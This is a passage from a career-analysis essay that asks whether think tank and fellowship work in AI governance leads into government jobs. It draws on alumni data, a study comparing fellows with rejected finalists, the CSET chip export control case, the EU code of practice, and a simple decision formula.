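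These figures are rough. The 80 percent came from a quick exercise that relied partly on AI tools and didn't formally define working in AI safety. The profiles also cover only the third to a half of alumni who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field have less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, the true share could range from 40 percent, if nobody in the missing half worked in AI safety, to 90 percent, if everyone did. The profiles could also leave out public servants, since people in intelligence and defense jobs often keep their careers off the internet.

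The records are more reliable on repeat fellowships because counting them takes less judgment. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so a few did both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
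| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The shares for "after" are probably too low, because current participants have not had time to do another fellowship. Even so, about one in five ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, and ERA and GovAI had 13 people in common. The records also include nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, even though only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship. The link counts are therefore less reliable than the percentages.

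A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign, since someone changing careers may need six months of funding and supervision rather than three. But the third premise depends on where the fellowships lead. A person who goes from ERA to GovAI to IAPS may still be no closer to a government job, yet she would count as a success each time in a retention figure such as 80 percent.

### Selection can work in both directions

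Selection can make think tanks look like a better route into government than they are. They choose able people who care about policy, and some of them, like several of IAPS's 2026 fellows, already have government experience. If these fellows return to government, the fellowship may have had little to do with it.

Some think tank fellows cannot enter government, such as foreigners who don't meet its nationality rules. They lower the share of alumni in public service, however good the fellowship is. So does an American who took a think tank job in 2025 because her preferred agency wasn't hiring. If half of an organization's alumni were ineligible for government jobs, and 15 percent of all its alumni worked in government, the rate among eligible alumni would be 30 percent.

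The share of think tank researchers who enter government neither confirms nor refutes the premise that think tank work helps people get government jobs. Measuring that effect requires comparing the researchers with similarly qualified people who wanted the same think tank jobs but didn't get them.

### Linos and colleagues' comparison of fellows and finalists

Linos and colleagues made this kind of comparison for four American programs that place people inside government: Foster America, Govern for America, the Public Rights Project and the now-closed Presidential Management Fellows program. The programs give people with little public sector experience jobs alongside career civil servants for one or two years. The researchers followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts. They compared participants with finalists who reached the last stage of selection but didn't get an offer or, in some programs,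 a placement.

The career histories came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. They covered up to 19 years per person, including about ten before the application, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose, for example, that 20 percent of both groups worked in government before applying, and that afterwards 70 percent of fellows and 40 percent of finalists did. The fellows' rate rose by 50 points and the finalists' by 20, so the estimated effect would be 30 points. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a stronger lifelong interest in public service, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the fellowship.

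A study by Linos and colleagues, published in *Public Administration Review* in July 2025, found that in the year right after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a job in federal, state or local government. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the program began, six or seven years after the fellows had finished. The researchers found no sign that the gap arose because fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind or less likely to be in graduate school.

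This is a large effect, and much better evidence than any think tank's alumni figures. Its main weakness is that the programs did not reject finalists at random. Selectors presumably preferred candidates who seemed more committed to government. Where the finalists include people who won a place but never found a host, some of those people may have stopped looking because they had a better offer elsewhere. Both would make the effect look larger than it is. The career histories from before the application address part of this problem, but they don't account for people who changed their minds while applying.

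Even without a fellowship, 57 percent of the finalists worked in government at some point in the following years. This figure includes people who were in government only briefly, so subtracting it from the rate for fellows in any single year would be a mistake. But it shows how high the baseline can be among people who want to work in government. If a think tank hired similar people and half of them later worked in government, that would not be evidence that the think tank had helped them get there.

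The finalists who stayed out of government also took relevant jobs. They were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting or law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. A finalist who took a job at CSET, which is part of Georgetown, would probably have counted as working in academia. In this study, then, a job at a university policy center looks like one alternative for people who miss out on government jobs.

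### Why the 30 points do not carry over to think tanks

The fellows in the study already worked for the government when their fellowships ended. They had colleagues and a manager who knew their work, and some could become permanent employees without applying again. Part of the 30 points comes from people staying where they already worked. A GovAI fellow, by contrast, has to get a government job from outside after she finishes her three months in London.

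Linos told the Harvard Kennedy School that a slow and confusing application process, rather than a lack of motivation, keeps young people out of government. In her view, fellowships help by letting people apply once and then matching them with jobs, giving them a group of peers, and carrying prestige. Think tanks can offer peers and prestige, but only a few have any arrangement for matching people with jobs. If Linos is right that access is the obstacle, CSET's loans to agencies and Horizon's placements in government offices should help much more than a research fellowship with no placement.

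That remains a guess, since the study did not test which features of the programs produced the effect. The study's project page, The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, lists that question as a subject for future research. If most of the benefit came from prestige, or from having a group of ambitious friends who hear about vacancies, more of it would carry over to GovAI.

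Working in government doesn't guarantee that people stay there. Researcher Sarah Schacht traced 438 former fellows of three programs that brought technologists and other outsiders into public service for a year or two. According to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, only 76, or 17 percent, were still working in government two jobs later. The rate was 20 percent for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17 percent for Fuse Corps and 16 percent for Code for America. About a fifth of all the fellows became government vendors within two years.

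Schacht's 17 percent and the 30 points can both be right, because they measure different things. The 17 percent is a rate among fellows, with no comparison group. If only 5 percent of similar technologists would otherwise have been in government, the programs added 12 points. Many of the fellows were hard to trace online. The programs also advertised a "tour of duty", so they probably attracted people who planned to leave. Schacht also thought that fellows who wanted to stay often began looking too late, and should have started six to eight months before their fellowships ended.

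### Think tank staff in senior posts

Advice about think tanks often mentions how many of their people get top jobs when a new president takes office. Think tanks supplied over 60 percent of the State Department's assistant secretaries early in Barack Obama's presidency. By January 2018, at least 66 current or former Heritage Foundation employees had joined the first Trump administration. The Biden administration appointed more than 100 former think tank employees in its early months.

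The pattern continued in Trump's second term, with different organizations. The America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials after he left office in 2021, said in May 2025 that the administration had hired 73 of its alumni, according to Wikipedia's *America First Policy Institute*. They included Attorney General Pam Bondi and several other cabinet members. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by GPAHE, an advocacy group that opposes the institute, counts 27 former institute officials in the administration. It also counts 17 contributors to Project 2025, a policy plan that Heritage led, and eight people from Heritage itself. The institute's total is probably higher because it counted everyone it regarded as an alumnus, while GPAHE counted "principals".

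These counts show where presidents find senior officials. A junior researcher needs to know what share of think tank researchers become officials, which can be tiny even when a large share of officials come from think tanks. The State Department has roughly two dozen assistant secretaries, so 60 percent of them is about 15 people. If American think tanks employed 5,000 researchers (an invented figure), 15 would be 0.3 percent of them.

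Many of the appointees had also been officials before. GPAHE found that at least 27 people who worked or had worked at the America First Policy Institute had served in the first Trump administration. Axios reported in *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025) that when the institute's president, Brooke Rollins, left to join the cabinet, its new leadership team included a former interior secretary and a former acting secretary of homeland security.

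Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second term staffing record* names the institute, Heritage and the Center for Renewing America as the three outside groups to which Trump gave a key role in planning the new administration. An organization that helps prepare a president's staffing can place its own people far more easily than CSET or GovAI can. A young conservative who joined the institute in 2022 may have considerably improved her chances of a government job, but that depended on Trump winning the 2024 election.

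Senior officials also don't stay long. By Brookings' count, just under 30 percent of Trump's most senior White House staff left in the first year of his second term, compared with a little over a third in the first year of his first term. A think tank's tally of appointees can therefore be much larger than the number in office at any one time.

The appointment counts also leave out nearly all the junior staff who follow a boss into government or get a job there on her recommendation, so the counts can't show how often either happens.

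### Comparing accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

The third premise is plausible but unproven. Some researchers clearly move from think tanks into government, and CSET's early count suggests that a substantial number did so at one center. But no think tank or AI policy fellowship seems to have published a comparison with similar people who did not get in. The effect is probably positive for staff at organizations that lend people to agencies, since they get some of the access that the fellows in Linos and colleagues' study had. For three-month research fellows, it is probably well below 30 points and could be close to zero.

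GovAI could find out by comparing candidates who just received an offer with those who reached the interview and just missed one, since the two groups should be very similar. It turns away far more candidates than it accepts, and its selection process already ranks them. Its new database covers only alumni, so it would also need to follow the careers of the rejected finalists. There is a precedent in medicine, where *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied the careers of 3,075 applicants to a training program at the National Institutes of Health, including those it rejected.

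The best version would include a small lottery. If GovAI had ten places left and 20 candidates its interviewers couldn't rank, it could draw ten names at random and compare the two groups years later, knowing that only chance had decided who got a place. This would cost almost nothing, and GovAI wouldn't have to turn away anyone it clearly preferred.

A study like this needs enough people. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number required in each group is about

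n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of accepted and rejected applicants who enter public service. To tell 40 percent from 30 percent, GovAI would need about 353 people in each group. It expected to host around 100 seasonal fellows in 2026, so that would take about four years of cohorts, and longer if it used only candidates near the cutoff. To detect an effect of 30 points, with rates of 60 and 30 percent, 40 people in each group would be enough, or less than half of one year's intake. If GovAI, IAPS and ERA pooled their applicants, they could get an answer sooner.

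Some rejected finalists would get into another program, which would make the effect look smaller. Suppose everyone GovAI accepted took up the place, and a quarter of the people it rejected went to IAPS or a similar think tank. If accepted applicants were then 9 points more likely to enter government, the estimated effect of think tank work in general would be 9 divided by 0.75, or 12 points. This assumes that the programs are about equally useful and that a GovAI offer affects a person's career only through the fellowship. The researchers should also compare everyone who got an offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. Some will have declined because a government department had just hired them, and leaving them out would make the fellowship look better than it is.

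They would also have to define public service before looking at the results. It would be sensible to count loans and secondments separately from other government jobs, and to record where people are and how long they have spent in public service after one, three, five and eight years. One year is too soon, because many accepted applicants would still be at think tanks. Eight years is a long wait in AI policy, but GovAI has trained researchers for long enough to start with its past applicants, if it has kept the records.

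## When outside research takes the place of public service

Many people who work at think tanks never enter public service. If the fourth premise is right that outside work can achieve similar ends, governments lose little when these people stay out. But the premise covers both a person staying out of government and an outside organization doing the government's work, which are different things.

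The government can lose a researcher without losing research it would have done. Suppose an economist turns down a job at the US Commerce Department to join GovAI, where researchers recently ran a randomized trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34 to 140 percent on most of the tasks they tested. The government has lost an economist, but Commerce was probably never going to run that trial.

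Suppose a Canadian at CSET studies the Chinese military's purchase records. She is not eligible for most federal jobs, so the government has not lost a potential employee, but federal employees could do her work. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 of these records from 2020. It recommended that the government itself collect and study more Chinese-language material, and cited earlier CSET work calling for a government-sponsored unit to do so.

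### What outsiders can do and what only officials can do

Outside researchers have more time than government officials. P. J. Crowley, who has worked at both the State Department and the Center for American Progress, compared government to a treadmill on which others have already set the boundaries, and said a think tank analyst starts with a blank piece of paper. Another former State Department official thought that nobody there learned anything after arriving and that people relied on what they already knew. GovAI researchers have forecast how many AI models will pass various thresholds of training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) through 2028. A regulator who wants a rule to cover only a handful of models needs a forecast like this but may not have the weeks it takes to make one.

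Outsiders can also publish their findings. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, used Chinese military documents to argue that limits on chip sales still slow the Chinese military's use of AI. An intelligence analyst might reach the same conclusion from better evidence but be unable to share it with anyone who lacks a clearance.

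Outside researchers have no minister or agency head above them, so they can say that a government policy is failing. But they do have bosses and donors. Daniel Drezner recalls a think tank boss who seemed to know which conclusions he wanted from a report and checked that the analysis led to them.

Officials have legal authority, budgets, classified information and responsibility for the results. 80,000 Hours thinks implementation is in many cases a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas. Implementation includes getting the details right, settling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up.

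| Task in AI governance | Who is better placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and translating public evidence | Outsiders | Time and freedom to publish |
| Forecasting and comparing policy options | Outsiders | Time |
| Criticizing a government's AI policy | Outsiders | No chain of command |
| Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities | Both | Officials know about secret threats, and outsiders can publish more |
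| Drafting technical standards and codes | Both | Outsiders often know the subject better, but officials approve the text |
| Granting or refusing export licenses | Officials | Legal authority |
| Negotiating with other countries | Officials | Power to make commitments |
| Enforcing rules against AI companies | Officials | Legal authority and responsibility |

The division is less sharp than the table suggests. Analysts at RAND's FFRDCs can work with classified material. Governments also employ researchers, including at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models for national security risks. So people who like research can also do it inside government.

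### CSET and the chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET's work mattered, and career advisers often cite the restrictions as proof that a think tank can change policy, but officials had already supplied an essential part of the plan.

In 2019 the first Trump administration barred companies from selling American technology to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, without a license. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, companies avoided the restriction by shipping from other countries. In 2020 officials responded by extending an obscure provision, the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. They could then stop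 a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei.

Researchers outside government were working out where else this power could be used effectively. At CSET, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress set up, recommended export controls in 2021. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

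Many of the researchers then became officials. Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan went from CSET to the White House in 2021. Chris McGuire, the commission's research director, also went to the White House that year. Buchanan was later the White House special adviser for AI, and Allen introduced him by that title in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

Their work there was very different from writing reports. McGuire and Chhabra worked with colleagues who specialized in economics to identify the points in the supply chain where controls would be effective and the legal means of imposing them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026). Senior officials approved an internal strategy paper in the summer of 2021. An initial plan was ready by the end of the year, and the departments then argued about it for months.

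The Treasury was the most vocal opponent of the controls. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and thought it wiser to keep China dependent on American chips, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. They thought cutting off supply would push China to build its own industry, and that it might end up less dependent and just as capable. But research by CSET and the commission indicated that China would struggle to replace foreign suppliers because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking equipment, which relied on American technology. Biden sided with the advocates of controls.

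The timing depended partly on China's reaction to an August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. China held large military exercises, and one official told the Carnegie Endowment that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger."

The final rule matched CSET's advice only in part. *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, found 24 Chinese military contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. Probably none of the 97 had needed an export license. The paper recommended controls based on a chip's technical characteristics, since the military could easily hide behind intermediaries. The October rule took this approach, covering chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Exporters could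 apply for a license but should expect a refusal.

However, the same CSET analysts wanted the United States to act with its allies, and warned that a ban on AI chips for the whole of China could backfire. The administration imposed what was in practice a nationwide ban without any other country's support, as War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) points out. Officials had decided that going first would help persuade the Netherlands and Japan, and by the end of January 2023 both had agreed to follow. *Silicon Twist* also came out months after the initial plan was ready, so it can't have inspired that plan, though CSET's earlier reports may have.

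CSET's research probably did more to shape the controls and strengthen the case for them than to determine whether the United States acted at all. The Trump administration had already moved in this direction, and the commission made similar recommendations. CSET's people seem to have mattered at least as much as its papers. If Chhabra had stayed at Georgetown, the White House could still have read the reports, but somebody else would have had to win over the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. Several former officials described him as a key architect of the policy because he won them over.

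The chip controls are a poor example of outside research replacing public service. The ideas came partly from outside government, but some of the people who developed them then spent more than a year inside it getting them adopted. The case better supports the premise that outside work is a stepping stone into government.

Officials also did most of the work after 2022. Nvidia designed slower chips that the rule allowed it to sell in China, and in 2023 the Commerce Department banned those too. Before that decision, Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly as good as one of the slower models, but the White House and three other departments refused. Outside analysts could recommend a threshold to any of these officials but had no vote on the decision.

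In August 2025 the second Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some restricted chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls on overseas data centers, restricting chip sales to third-party centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requiring licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Researchers who helped bring about the 2022 rule can't assume that it will last.

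### Markus Anderljung and the EU code of practice

Markus Anderljung's work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better evidence for the fourth premise, because he helped write an official document while staying at GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models, but says little about how. The code gives them a detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

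The European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 13 independent experts to chair working groups for the code instead of having its own staff draft it. Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs. The Commission also invited comments from AI companies, civil society groups and national governments, and nearly a thousand people took part. The AI Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025, only nine months after the act came into force, and the final text appeared on July 10.

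Here an outsider did work that officials normally do, and the result had a recognized place in the law. Anderljung probably had more influence on these rules than a junior Commission official would have. Other GovAI staff gave the Commission's research service expert opinions on which models the act covers, and Alan Chan began contributing to a separate code on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

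It is hard to say how much Anderljung changed the text. The chairs worked as a group and revised several drafts in response to comments from companies and others. Without a record of who proposed which clause, readers can't tell his contribution from the other chairs'. If he had declined, the Commission would presumably have appointed another expert, perhaps with similar views.

The Commission also kept the decisions that carried legal weight. It chose the chairs, assessed whether the finished code was adequate, and is responsible for enforcing the act. Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy when he took the role, so his example is little evidence of what a researcher in her first job could do.

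GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies, and in 2026 it planned research on how they can comply with new rules, including the EU's. Its staff therefore work on the same rules from both sides, which makes their advice better informed. But some people will also see a conflict of interest, since an organization that helps write rules becomes more important when companies need help following them. An official in the same position would have to follow public ethics rules, which may not fully apply to an outside adviser.

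### RAND's study of the Pentagon's AI office

The effects of contract research should be easier to trace, because a client has asked for the research. In 2019, after Congress called for a study, researchers at RAND's National Defense Research Institute, one of its FFRDCs, assessed how ready the Pentagon was to use AI. They concluded that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office meant to spread AI through the military, lacked the authority and resource commitments to succeed, and recommended giving it powers that matched its mission.

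At the start of 2021 Congress passed a law that placed the center directly under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and gave its director authority to buy technology. This was close to what RAND had advised. But the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also recommended moving the center closer to the top of the Pentagon, and the center's leaders had obvious reasons to want more power. RAND's advice may have been decisive, or it may have given members of Congress a respectable reason to do what they already intended. The arrangement lasted little more than a year before the Pentagon merged the center into a larger office.

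Pentagon staff could have done the review, so RAND was replacing government work. An outside organization was probably the better choice, because employees would have found it awkward to report that their own department had set up an office to fail. But Congress and the Pentagon still had to make the changes.

### Why influence is so hard to measure

A researcher who wants to know what her work achieved has to estimate two quantities:

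contribution = (change in the chance that a policy happens) × (value of the policy)

In an invented example, the chip controls had a 70 percent chance of happening without CSET and an 80 percent chance with it. CSET would then deserve credit for one-tenth of the policy's value. Nobody can observe the probability without CSET, and people who worked on a policy have reason to guess low, because a lower figure makes their contribution look larger.

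The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave about $52 billion to American chip manufacturing, shows how hard it is to tell how much credit a policy center deserves for a law. Dewey Murdick, who then ran CSET, wrote that a few of its analysts had contributed to the change in thinking behind the act. He also said that experts had known about the supply chain's weaknesses for decades. The Carnegie Endowment traces the law to a 2021 bill by Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, chip factory funding that Congress had already authorized, and long lobbying by the White House and the Commerce Secretary. Murdick's claim may well be true, but the law had many other causes.

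A policy can also do more harm than good. If the Treasury was right about chip controls, the controls gave China a reason to build its chip industry faster, and anyone who made them more likely did harm. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary who enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand." The Emerging Technology Observatory defends restrictions on China's access to chips, but it is part of CSET, whose former staff helped design them. An evaluation by people who had no part in the policy would be more convincing.

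Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of research on AI governance may prove useless. Results take years to appear, and even after a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a particular paper made a difference or whether the policy was good. A researcher can therefore spend a decade on work that has no effect and not know it.

Influence is easier to see when a policy has a measurable result. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that works on programs for poor Americans, helped develop and promote a rule that makes infant formula companies bid for contracts with a federal nutrition program. The Department of Agriculture put the savings at $1.8 billion a year. Others also worked on the rule, but they can at least agree on whether it worked. AI governance often aims to prevent disasters that have never happened, so when none occurs, it may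 be hard to tell whether a policy prevented one or there was no danger to begin with.

Officials face much of the same uncertainty. A civil servant who helps write an AI rule can't be sure that it did any good, but she can at least see which of her sentences ended up in it. Her mistakes are also more serious because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. That is an advantage of working outside government, particularly for people who are still learning the subject.

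### Whether researchers can stay

Outside research can replace a whole career in government only if a researcher can keep doing it. This is difficult at most American think tanks because they have few posts between assistant and senior researcher.

Few research assistants can move up to a senior post in the same program. If a program has one senior researcher who stays for ten years and two assistant posts that turn over every two and a half years, eight assistants pass through for every senior vacancy. Even if the program always promoted from within, only one in eight could get the senior post. In practice, former officials also compete for it and often win.

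A junior think tank job is therefore unlikely to keep anyone out of government for long. Where people go next matters more for the fourth premise than their years as assistants.

Staff who don't do research often have better prospects than researchers, since think tanks tend to have clearer promotion paths in communications, finance and operations. Many of them also leave after a few years, however, and senior posts often go to candidates with long experience elsewhere. For researchers, promotion also brings fundraising duties, which can leave less time for the work that attracted them.

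GovAI currently offers more room to advance than most centers. John Halstead joined as a one-year Research Scholar, then took a more permanent post as a Research Fellow, and now leads the team that studies how people might misuse AI. In 2026 GovAI aimed to expand its research team of 17 by 25 to 50 percent, or four to eight posts. This growth creates mid-level jobs, but it depends on donors, and once a team stops growing, jobs open up only when someone leaves.

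Helen Toner's career shows that someone can reach the top of a policy center without having worked in government. She has been at CSET since its founding in 2019, first as director of strategy. She later ran a technical research grant program, worth millions of dollars according to CSET, before taking over the center. Her CSET biography lists no government job. She has testified before several congressional committees and advised cabinet officials, so she has had much of the access that people hope to get from public service.

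But Toner joined CSET in a senior role when it was new, after working for its funder, rather than working her way up from research assistant. CSET also had unusually long grants, and her seat on OpenAI's board made her far better known than most think tank researchers. CSET's senior posts are now filled. It advertised a rare opening at that level in 2026, for national security research, but a junior analyst would have had to compete with outsiders for it.

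### Whether outside advice weakens government

Outside research may help a government with a current problem but leave it less able to solve later ones. In 1994 the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes described a "hollowing out" of the state, in which privatization, contracting out and the transfer of powers to other bodies left central government able to do less by itself. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington made a related argument about consulting firms in *The Big Con* (2023). When a department gives a difficult task to consultants, its own staff get no practice at it. They are then less able to do the task next time or to judge whether the consultants did it well, so the department hires consultants again.

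Think tanks differ from consulting firms in ways that weaken the argument. CSET and GovAI don't charge governments for each piece of advice, so they have less to gain from keeping officials dependent. They publish most of their work, so officials can learn from it and rivals can criticize it. They also train people who go on to work in government, whereas consulting firms usually prefer to keep their best staff.

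However, a department that can read CSET's translations for free may find it harder to justify hiring its own analysts, and donors then decide which subjects get attention. If the donors lose interest, the department has neither the outside research nor analysts of its own. RAND's FFRDCs face less of this risk because they have long agreements with their sponsors, but the government still relies on another organization's staff for part of its expertise.

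Events in 2025 showed that a country can have a lot of expertise outside government and still be unable to carry out its own policy. The Trump administration cut the staff of the National Security Council heavily, and many specialists left the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Wire China reported that license approvals nearly stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting. One former official compared the situation to running a nuclear nonproliferation policy "with no physicists." CSET, CSIS and RAND still employed many people who understood chips, but none of them could approve a license. The episode doesn't show that relying on think tanks caused the department to lose its specialists, because the losses came from political decisions and the administration had also put trade talks with China first.

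The usual reply is that governments have no real choice. They hire slowly and can't match what AI companies pay, and the technology changes faster than a department can create a new type of job. GovAI describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce." The European Commission had nine months to produce a code on a subject few of its officials knew well. If it had trained its own drafters first, the companies would have had no code to follow when their obligations began.

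This is a good argument for using outsiders in an emergency, but a weaker one for relying on them permanently. The UK built its own expertise quite quickly when it created the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired people from AI companies and research groups, including Jade Leung. Governments can evidently recruit some of these experts if they set up an organization that experts want to join. Secondments are a compromise, since the researcher brings her knowledge into the department and officials learn by working beside her, but she takes some of it with her when she leaves.

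### What one more outside researcher adds

The fourth premise is easier to defend for organizations than for individuals. CSET produced evidence that officials used, and GovAI supplied a drafter for an important code. Whether a particular person does as much good at a think tank as she would in government also depends on who would otherwise have had each job.

If someone who would have worked in government joins a think tank instead, the government usually hires somebody else, so it loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed. The think tank's gain is limited in the same way, because it would also have hired somebody else. GovAI rejects so many applicants that the best of them may be nearly as good as the last one it accepts. If so, an additional strong applicant adds little to GovAI's output, even if that output is valuable.

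In government the difference may be larger. A congressional office or a licensing team may have one person who understands AI, or none, and a replacement might know much less. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published applicant numbers for these jobs. A junior official may also spend years on tasks where her expertise hardly matters, and a researcher with a rare skill, such as reading Chinese procurement documents, can be just as hard to replace at a think tank.

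A researcher outside government also needs somebody inside it to use her work. The Commission had to invite Anderljung, and the White House had to want export controls. If her government has no interest in her subject, she can keep working on it until that changes, while an official often can't because her superiors set her tasks. CSET's researchers were studying chips in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and had material ready when a new administration wanted it. Outside work may achieve more than a government job on questions that officials aren't yet asking. Once a government has decided to act, it mostly needs people to write the rule, defend it against other departments and enforce it, which a think tank can't do.

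## Choosing between a think tank and a direct application to government

Someone deciding where to apply can't know whether officials will want expertise in her subject in three years, whether either application will succeed, or how much she would get done in each job. She can still work out which of these unknowns matters most to her choice.

Let T be the number of years that matter to her, counted from today, and let a year in government be worth 1. The other quantities are:

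- p: the chance that a direct application to government succeeds
- w: the years before she starts work in government
- q: the chance that an application to a think tank succeeds
- u: the years before she starts work at the think tank
- s: the years she stays there before trying to move
- v: the value of a year at the think tank
- c: the chance that she then moves into government

If she doesn't move, she carries on with think tank work worth v a year. So:

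value of applying directly = p(T − w)

value of applying to a think tank = q[vs + (T − u − s)(c + (1 − c)v)]

Here c is her total chance of moving into government if she takes the think tank job, not just the part the job causes, because the comparison with applying directly already accounts for what she would do otherwise.

The numbers in this example are invented. A direct application takes a year and has a 30 percent chance of success. A think tank job takes six months to get and lasts two years, after which 40 percent of people move into government and the rest stay in think tank work. If only the next five years matter and a think tank year is worth half a government year, applying directly is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 government years, and a think tank offer is worth 0.5 × 2 + 2.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.75. The think tank is then the better bet if q, the chance of getting an offer, is above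 1.2 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.44.

| Years that matter (T) | Lowest q at which the think tank wins, v = 0.5 | Lowest q at which the think tank wins, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

A short time horizon weakens the case for the think tank route when think tank years are worth little in themselves. If they are worth only a fifth as much as government years, almost all of the job's value comes from the government work that follows, and a three-year horizon leaves only half a year for that work. If they are worth half as much, the horizon hardly matters, so expecting the big decisions on AI soon is not, on its own, a reason to avoid think tanks.

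The chance of moving into government matters most to the same people. If nobody ever moved (c = 0), the lowest q over five years would rise only from 0.44 to 0.53 at v = 0.5. At v = 0.2, the lowest q would be above 1, so even a guaranteed think tank job would be worse than a direct application.

These thresholds are high. A strong candidate who enters six fellowship rounds in a year might have a q of 0.47, which barely meets the threshold in the more favorable column, and an average applicant's q would be under 0.03. But p could be far below 0.3 for a government job in AI policy, and halving p halves every threshold.

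### What the formula leaves out

Most people can apply to both. With five years, v = 0.5 and q = 0.4, applying directly is worth 1.2 and applying to a think tank 1.1. Someone who applies to both and takes a government offer if she gets one can expect 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.1, or nearly 2.0. This assumes the two results are independent and the think tank will wait for her answer. If the think tank won't wait, she should take its job, since a certain 2.75 is better than a 30 percent chance of 4. She can still leave if the government offer arrives six months later, though her new employer won't like it.

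The formula also assumes the direct applicant applies only once. If she could reapply every year with the same odds, the direct route would be worth about 2.2 over five years, and the think tank would need a q of 0.81 to beat it. The real effect is probably smaller, because whatever caused one rejection may cause the next, and people can reapply to think tanks too. Still, comparing a two-year think tank job with a single government application undervalues the direct route.

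The formula counts failure as zero, although most people who fail find other useful work. If that fallback job is worth 0.2 a year, the threshold at v = 0.5 rises only from 0.44 to 0.46. But if the think tank job is no more useful than the fallback, applying directly is slightly better, since a direct application is worth 1.76 and even a guaranteed think tank offer is worth only 1.7.

People also learn from either job whether the work suits them. Someone who hates writing policy papers can find that out in a three-month fellowship, and that may be a better reason to do one than anything in the formula.

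### What advisers recommended in 2025 and 2026

The right T depends on when someone expects the most important decisions about AI to be made. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a careers book by 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd, writes that some leading AI researchers see a 60 percent chance that AI systems will start to automate AI research by the end of 2028. A reader who agrees might set T at 3.

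For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, recommends short or part-time master's degrees over law degrees and doctorates. It also recommends applying for fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and considering jobs on congressional staffs. Those jobs often require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The recommendations don't include think tank research, although Horizon places some of its fellows at think tanks.

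80,000 Hours also thinks that three years on a congressional staff often signal deeper and more practical knowledge than three years at a think tank. It tells beginners to expect only some direct influence from think tank work and to value the job mainly for skills, contacts and credentials. In the formula, that means a low v and, with luck, a high c, so a short horizon counts against the think tank job. Both points are reasons for a beginner who thinks time is short to try to start in government.

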